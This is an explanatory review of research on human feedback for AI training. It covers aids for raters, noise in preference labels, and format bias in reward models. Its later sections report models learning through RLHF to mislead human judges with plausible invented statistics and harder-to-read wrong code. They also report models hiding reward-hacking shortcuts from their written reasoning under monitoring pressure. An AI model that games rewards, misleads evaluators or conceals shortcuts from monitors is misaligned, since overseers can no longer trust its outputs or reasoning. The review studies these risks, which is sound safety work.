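### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues later ran a third round with the same pool of raters, who had gained experience from earlier studies. Unassisted raters now scored 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences, up from 67.3% in the ten-group experiment. Evidence no longer gave a significant benefit, and the full fact-check with a confidence score now lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

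When people and the AI divided the work, overall accuracy was 90.3% with unassisted majority votes and 90.5% with votes by people shown evidence, a difference of about four sentences out of 1,918.

This also casts doubt on how much evidence contributed to the earlier score of 91.3%. That follow-up was open to people from previous experiments, but its results were compared with unassisted votes from the first round. Individually, the evidence-assisted raters scored 75.1%, only one point more than practised raters without help in the third round. Practice may therefore explain much of the two-point gain.

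Practised raters may have learned to find good evidence themselves, leaving little for the assistant to add. But the researchers compared group averages and did not follow individuals, so the results could also reflect weaker raters dropping out. In the third round, people could also join more than one condition, so some may have learned from the assistant before working without it.

Paying for accuracy did not have the same effect as practice. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were correct. Among raters who got no help, accuracy rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. The bonus also didn't stop raters from relying too much on the reasoning and verdict, so they probably needed more than motivation to resist a wrong conclusion.

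A developer who tests a form of help only once, on new raters, could keep using it after it has stopped working. Having some raters work without help from time to time would reveal this. The results may also change as AI improves, since a better fact-checker would leave people fewer sentences to check, and probably harder ones.

### Splitting two responses into claims

Raters often have to choose the more helpful of two long responses, which involves more than checking facts. They must read both, remember what each one covers and find the differences. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built an interface that does some of this work in three steps:

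1. **Splitting:** GPT-4o, a 2024 model, breaks each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, using the original words where possible.
2. **Ranking:** another model scores each claim's relevance to the user's question from 0 to 1, and less relevant claims appear in lighter grey.
3. **Linking:** software connects similar claims in the two responses, and GPT-4o labels each connection with a keyword.

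Raters can still read the original responses, and pointing at a claim highlights the related claims on the other side.

In one example from the paper, a sentence describes an actor who has written and directed two short films and is developing his first feature. The interface splits it into four claims:

- He has acting roles.
- He has written two short films.
- He has directed two short films.
- He is developing his feature debut.

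Suppose the user asked what the actor has directed, and the other response says he has directed three short films. The claim about acting should fade, and a line labelled "short films" might connect the two claims about directing. The rater would quickly see that the responses disagree but would still have to find out which number is right.

The example also shows how splitting can lose information. The original sentence implies that the actor wrote and directed the same two films. The separate claims would also be true if he had written two films and directed two others.

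### Accuracy and time with DxHF

The main experiment had 160 participants, who each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. They chose the more helpful response in 66.3% of comparisons with DxHF and 61.6% with the ordinary display, a significant difference of 4.7 points (p = 0.03). Comparisons took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF, so each additional correct choice required about six minutes of extra work.

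The gain was 6.4 points when Shi and colleagues left out participants who reported complete certainty. This fits the idea that splitting helps people who are unsure. But participants rated their certainty after using the interfaces, so the interface may have affected who counted as unsure.

All the participants worked from the same ten pairs of responses, so the experiment gives some evidence that the benefit would hold for other people, but much less that it would hold for other texts. The researchers had also removed short responses, pairs of very different lengths, and questions that required specialist knowledge.

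A smaller experiment with 36 people tested the features separately. Each person made three comparisons with each version, for a total of 108 per version. They chose correctly in 72 (66.7%) with the full interface, 71 (65.7%) without links and 68 (63.0%) without the grey shading. Participants rated the full version as the most useful, but the accuracy results can't show that either feature helped.

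Shi and colleagues also tested the idea on simulated raters, using a language model to score either whole responses or their claims. The raters chose between responses using the usual reward model's formula, but with the difference in scores multiplied by β, the rater's consistency. When β is zero, the rater chooses at random, and when β is high, the rater almost always picks the response with the higher score. Splitting combined with ranking and linking gave the best results at every level of consistency.

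This advantage may partly come from how the paper scores split responses. It describes the score as the average of the claims' scores, but its formula adds them up. Suppose two whole responses score 0.7 and 0.6. With β = 2, the rater prefers the better one 55% of the time. If each response is split into ten claims with those same scores, the totals are 7 and 6, and the probability rises to 88%, so the rater would look more accurate only because the scores were added instead of averaged.

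### Popular votes as the correct answer

In these experiments, a choice counted as "correct" if it matched the label in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. Shi and colleagues describe these labels as the most popular votes. There is no reliable source to check helpfulness against, so a rater who disagrees with the most popular vote is not necessarily wrong.

Disagreement is common in this kind of data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs in one dataset. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), even researchers agreed on only 73% of comparisons between summaries. A majority vote of three paid labellers matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller, so voting can remove some of the noise.

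HH-RLHF may be noisier than other preference datasets. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), researchers reversed some of the labels in several datasets before training reward models on them. The models trained on HH-RLHF became unsure more quickly than most of the others, which suggests that its labels contained more errors to begin with. The dataset also has many pairs of similar responses, which are hard to choose between.

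Random errors in the labels would make DxHF look less useful than it is. Let n be the share of labels that are wrong, and let a be how often a rater picks the truly better response. The rater matches the label with probability

a(1 − n) + (1 − a)n

If a fraction n of the labels is wrong at random, the observed difference between two interfaces is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2n. If 20% were wrong, the observed gain of 4.7 points would correspond to a true gain of about 7.8 points.

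But errors in preference labels are not always random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many annotators answer without a real opinion, which can bias the labels in one direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority judgement of whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

Shi and colleagues report that DxHF brought people's choices closer to the voters' consensus. If the voters shared a bias, though, an interface could raise agreement with them by drawing attention to the same features that swayed them. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that DxHF could introduce a bias of its own. A test on responses with known errors or omissions would show more clearly whether it improves judgement.

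### Adding evidence or rearranging the text

Jain and colleagues' best form of help gives raters new information but not the AI's conclusion. DxHF rearranges the responses to make their differences easier to see, without adding information about the world. If both responses contain the same false claim, DxHF would link the two versions, and a rater might take the match as a sign that the claim is true. Evidence from the web could expose the error, but it would not show which of two accurate responses answers the question better.

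Both forms of help can bias raters, because an AI selects what to bring to their attention. The fact-checker may select quotations that support only one side. DxHF's ranking may fade a claim that seems irrelevant but contains a serious mistake. Raters can open the full search results or the original responses, but doing so takes extra effort.

Shi and colleagues warn that DxHF is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, which depend on the text as a whole. A reply to someone who has lost a job might contain the right advice but sound cold, and DxHF's list of claims would hide this. One participant pointed out that people using DxHF might not read the whole response, and that analysing its parts could mislead them. The ordinary display may be better for such judgements.

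For long factual responses, an interface could combine the two approaches by splitting each response into claims and showing quotations from outside sources beside each claim, without a verdict. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker already splits sentences into claims, but it displays them as part of its reasoning, so raters who saw only the evidence did not see the claims. Their experiment therefore does not show whether listing the claims beside the evidence would help people further or just give them more to read.

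## How raters' taste in explanations enters trained models

Tools such as DxHF are designed to improve raters' choices before developers train on them. If those choices still reflect a taste for certain formats, the reward model learns that taste, and training then adjusts the language model to match it.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose a rater compares answers A and B. Let q be the quality of an answer's content and s the appeal of its style, such as its headings or its confident tone. With a style term added, the usual reward model's formula (the Bradley–Terry model) becomes

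P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[(q_A − q_B) + (s_A − s_B)]))

For example, suppose A's content is worse by 0.5. If the two styles are equally appealing, raters prefer A about 38% of the time. If A's style is more appealing by 0.8, its total lead is 0.3, and raters prefer it about 57% of the time.

The reward model learns from the raters' choices, not their reasons, so it scores A 0.3 higher than B. Training can greatly amplify this small difference. The usual methods raise the language model's scores but penalize it for moving too far from its original behaviour. At the ideal balance, a score lead of d multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(d/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1 and a lead of 0.3, the odds rise by a factor of e^3, or about 20. A model that used to write the two answers equally often would now write A, the worse one, about 95% of the time.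 Real training only approximates this balance, but it also shifts the odds towards A.

### What raters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts, most of them written by models, while another group marked specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the quality ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

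The researchers then told models to answer either cautiously or assertively, without showing raters these instructions, and checked a sample of the answers for factual errors themselves. Raters missed more errors when the answers were assertive. They also reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious answers. Those answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

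Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, but better answers may also sound more confident, so the correlation doesn't show that raters reward assertiveness itself. The errors raters missed are stronger evidence of a bias. Individual readers also tend to trust confident wording, but when raters do, the errors they miss can enter the training data.

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two unnamed models. The preferred answers were longer, averaging 192 words against 160, and were more likely to contain bold type and lists. Users may have preferred some of these answers on merit, since a longer answer can include more useful information.

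To better isolate the effect of each feature, such as bold type, the researchers took 200 answers that had it and made copies without it. Automated judges then compared the two versions of each answer. A judge with no preference would choose each version half the time. The table shows how often some of the judges chose the version with the feature, counting ties as half.

| Judge | Bold type | Lists | Emojis |
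|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |

These automated judges all strongly favored bold type but differed on emojis. No people judged these pairs, so the test doesn't show how much format sways human raters.

In *Search Arena*, the largest of these citation studies, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on answers from models that could search the web. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model with added terms for normalized features such as length and number of citations. The last column below converts each coefficient into an answer's chance of beating one that is a unit lower on that feature and otherwise equal.

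| Feature | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length, all questions | 0.334 | 58% |
| Length, simple factual questions | 0.156 | 54% |
| Number of citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.29 | 57% |
| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.27 | 57% |

Users favoured answers with irrelevant citations almost as much as those with supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect on users' preferences. One likely reason is that many users don't open the links, as Kim and colleagues found in their experiment with clickable sources.

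The last two coefficients come from only about 800 conversations, in which a language model judged whether each source supported the claim. Miroyan and colleagues also stress that their results are correlational. Answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in ways the analysis didn't measure. An experiment could control for this by swapping the links in otherwise identical answers.

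### How training amplifies a bias

A reward model can learn to prefer certain formatting from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing lists or bold type from a set of comparisons, then added pairs that differed only in that the preferred answer had a list. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51.0% to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. When pairs favouring bold type made up 0.7% of the data, the preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88.0%.

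This setup made the reward model unusually easy to influence, because the added pairs were its only evidence about lists. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other comparisons would involve lists, and some would favour the answer without one. The result still shows that a small group of raters with a consistent taste for some feature could influence a reward model if the rest of the data contain little evidence about that feature.

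The researchers next used their reward models to train language models. Some training methods score one batch of answers and train on it. Others repeat this with new answers that the model writes after each round. The repeated methods produced considerably more lists and bold type. After one round with 20,000 prompts, a model trained this way used them about as much as a model trained once on 60,000, and its use of them kept growing in later rounds.

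This is probably because changing the layout is easier than improving the content. If lists receive higher scores, a model can learn to add them to answers on almost any subject, but a better explanation of one medical study won't help it explain the next.

### Training that makes errors persuasive

Extra lists are easy to notice. A more serious possibility is that training makes errors harder to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models from 2023. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

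In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to judge the answer with the passage in front of them. The researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena. In the programming task, students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. The model's reward in this task came from passing the two easiest tests rather than from human ratings. The researchers chose those tests to imitate the simple checks that people usually ran.

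| Source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two easy program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three settings, although the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first setting, people's overall error rate after training was 58.5%, worse than guessing between the two answers.

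Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were more consistent and backed by plausible invented statistics or selective quotations. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass the tests the students wrote. When the models were instead rewarded for actual correctness, they improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

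Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. In a version of the article on the forum LessWrong, they acknowledge that their own evidence is "not comprehensive". According to a comment there, Wen maintains that the setup was realistic.

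The challenge mainly affects what we can conclude from the experiment about ordinary training. If bugs prevented the reward from tracking correctness, training would have rewarded the models much more for sounding right than for being right. The judgements still show that people who have a few minutes to evaluate a well-argued wrong answer can accept it. We don't yet know whether current training methods make such answers more common, and neither study tested a recent large model.

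### Adjusting for style

To correct for style, developers can measure features such as length and the number of lists, estimate their effects along with quality, and then leave the choice model's style term out when they calculate scores. In the earlier illustration, answer A would lose its 0.8 advantage from style, and the reward model would score it 0.5 below B.

This works only for features that developers think to measure. Counting lists is easy, but measuring whether an argument sounds more authoritative than its evidence justifies is much harder. The estimate can also be wrong if style and quality occur together. If careful answers tend to be longer, the estimated effect of length may include some of the value of care.

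A deeper objection is that good formatting is partly a real merit. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, students located errors better when they saw a solution one step at a time, with some other aids. A rater who prefers a clear layout may do so because it makes the answer easier to check. In the study by Miroyan and colleagues, length had a smaller effect for simple factual questions, which suggests that whether users want extra words depends on the question.

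Suppose 0.3 of A's style advantage reflects a real gain in clarity. A should then score 0.2 below B, but removing the whole style term puts it 0.5 below. If the real gain were 0.6, A should score 0.1 above B, and removing the whole term would reverse the correct ranking. Developers can't tell from raters' choices alone how much of the advantage is real. They would need separate evidence, such as an experiment on whether the format helps people find errors.

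### Changing the data or splitting the score

Another approach is to balance the training data. A developer could show the same content with and without a list, and include equal numbers of pairs in which each version wins. The data would then not train the reward model to favour lists in general. But balancing one feature may not correct biases towards others. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of FsfairX that other researchers had trained on data designed to reduce several biases, though not those towards bold type or lists. Its preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84.0%.

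Deleting the affected comparisons is simpler but wasteful. The researchers had to discard 57% of their data to remove every pair containing lists or bold type.

They got better results from a reward model that gives each answer two scores, q for quality and s for format. Training fits the sum of the two scores to the raters' choices. At the same time, it minimizes an extra penalty,

λ(|corr(q, n)| − corr(s, n))

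where n is the number of list items or bold words, corr is the correlation across a batch of answers, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pushes the correlation between quality scores and formatting towards zero, and moves the effect of formatting into s. Developers then use only q. (One sentence in the paper says to use the format score instead, but this is evidently a slip.)

The table compares the methods. The last four columns show how often the reward model picked the better response in four parts of RewardBench, a standard test.

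| Method | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Deleting affected pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two scores | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Splitting the score removed nearly all of the measured bias with little or no loss of accuracy, but the researchers had to adjust the method for rare features. Fewer than 2% of responses contained bold type, so many batches had none, and the correlation was unstable. Correcting for bold type alone lowered accuracy on the chat questions to as low as 81.5% before the researchers changed the method to skip batches without it.

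However, this test could not detect the loss of useful formatting, because the researchers had removed pairs in which only one response contained a list or bold type. They did this to keep format bias from affecting the results, but it also removed the pairs in which a list might have made one response clearer. The method treats any link between lists and quality as bias, even if some lists do improve a response.

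Raters can also score correctness and presentation separately. A developer could then require a minimum level of correctness before presentation counts, so that polish could not make up for a serious error. There is some evidence that more specific questions reduce format bias. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in a dataset where GPT-4 had separately scored qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness than in datasets based on general preferences.

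But scoring correctness separately doesn't ensure that raters judge it independently. Hosking and colleagues showed raters some responses that belonged to a different question. The raters correctly called them irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though a response's accuracy doesn't depend on the question asked. Their general impression of the responses had affected their judgement of the facts. Assertive wording could distort correctness scores in the same way, so a separate score may achieve little unless raters have the time and evidence to check correctness.

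### When training scores the reasoning itself

Besides rewarding answers and the explanations that accompany them, developers could reward or penalize the reasoning a model writes before it answers, for instance to discourage the shortcuts known as reward hacks.

Penalizing written reasoning that mentions a shortcut can fail. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.6, a shortcut earns 1, and the developer subtracts 0.5 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut.

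| Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

The penalty makes an honest attempt more rewarding than an openly described shortcut, but an unmentioned shortcut is still the most rewarding of all.

Something similar happened in Google's small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The share of unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng also quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) showing that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent.

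A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning could become. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, the model would mention 89. If the number of shortcuts then rose by 26%, as the signs of them did, there would be 126 at the end, and the model would mention about 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would see a slight improvement, and someone who counted suspicious words would see a large one, even though the number of shortcuts had increased.

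The comparison run, in which training had no access to the reasoning, supports the idea that the pressure reduced the mentions. It's unclear from the published passage whether shortcuts also became more common in that run, so the pressure may not have caused the 26% rise. Either way, the run provides no evidence that pressure on the reasoning made the model take fewer shortcuts.

*OpenAI detecta error en GPT-5 y descarta riesgos de seguridad inmediatos* (SDP Noticias, 2026) reports that OpenAI accidentally scored the reasoning of several GPT-5 series models during training. One of the faulty rewards, which scored how useful the model's work was, affected less than 0.6% of training samples for GPT-5.4 Thinking and less than 1.5% for GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no significant loss in its ability to monitor the models through their reasoning.

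Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* calls this evidence fairly reassuring and says it removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The two cases may differ because OpenAI's mistake affected so few samples.

OpenAI's policy is to keep such scores away from the reasoning, SDP Noticias reports. This is easiest when the explanation that raters see is separate from the reasoning that produced the answer, because developers can then reward a clear explanation without scoring the reasoning directly. In the system built by Malaviya and colleagues, the model answers from the same rationale that people read, so rewarding a rationale for its attractive format would also influence the text that determines the answer. The model might learn to write rationales that please raters but leave out information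 needed for the answer.
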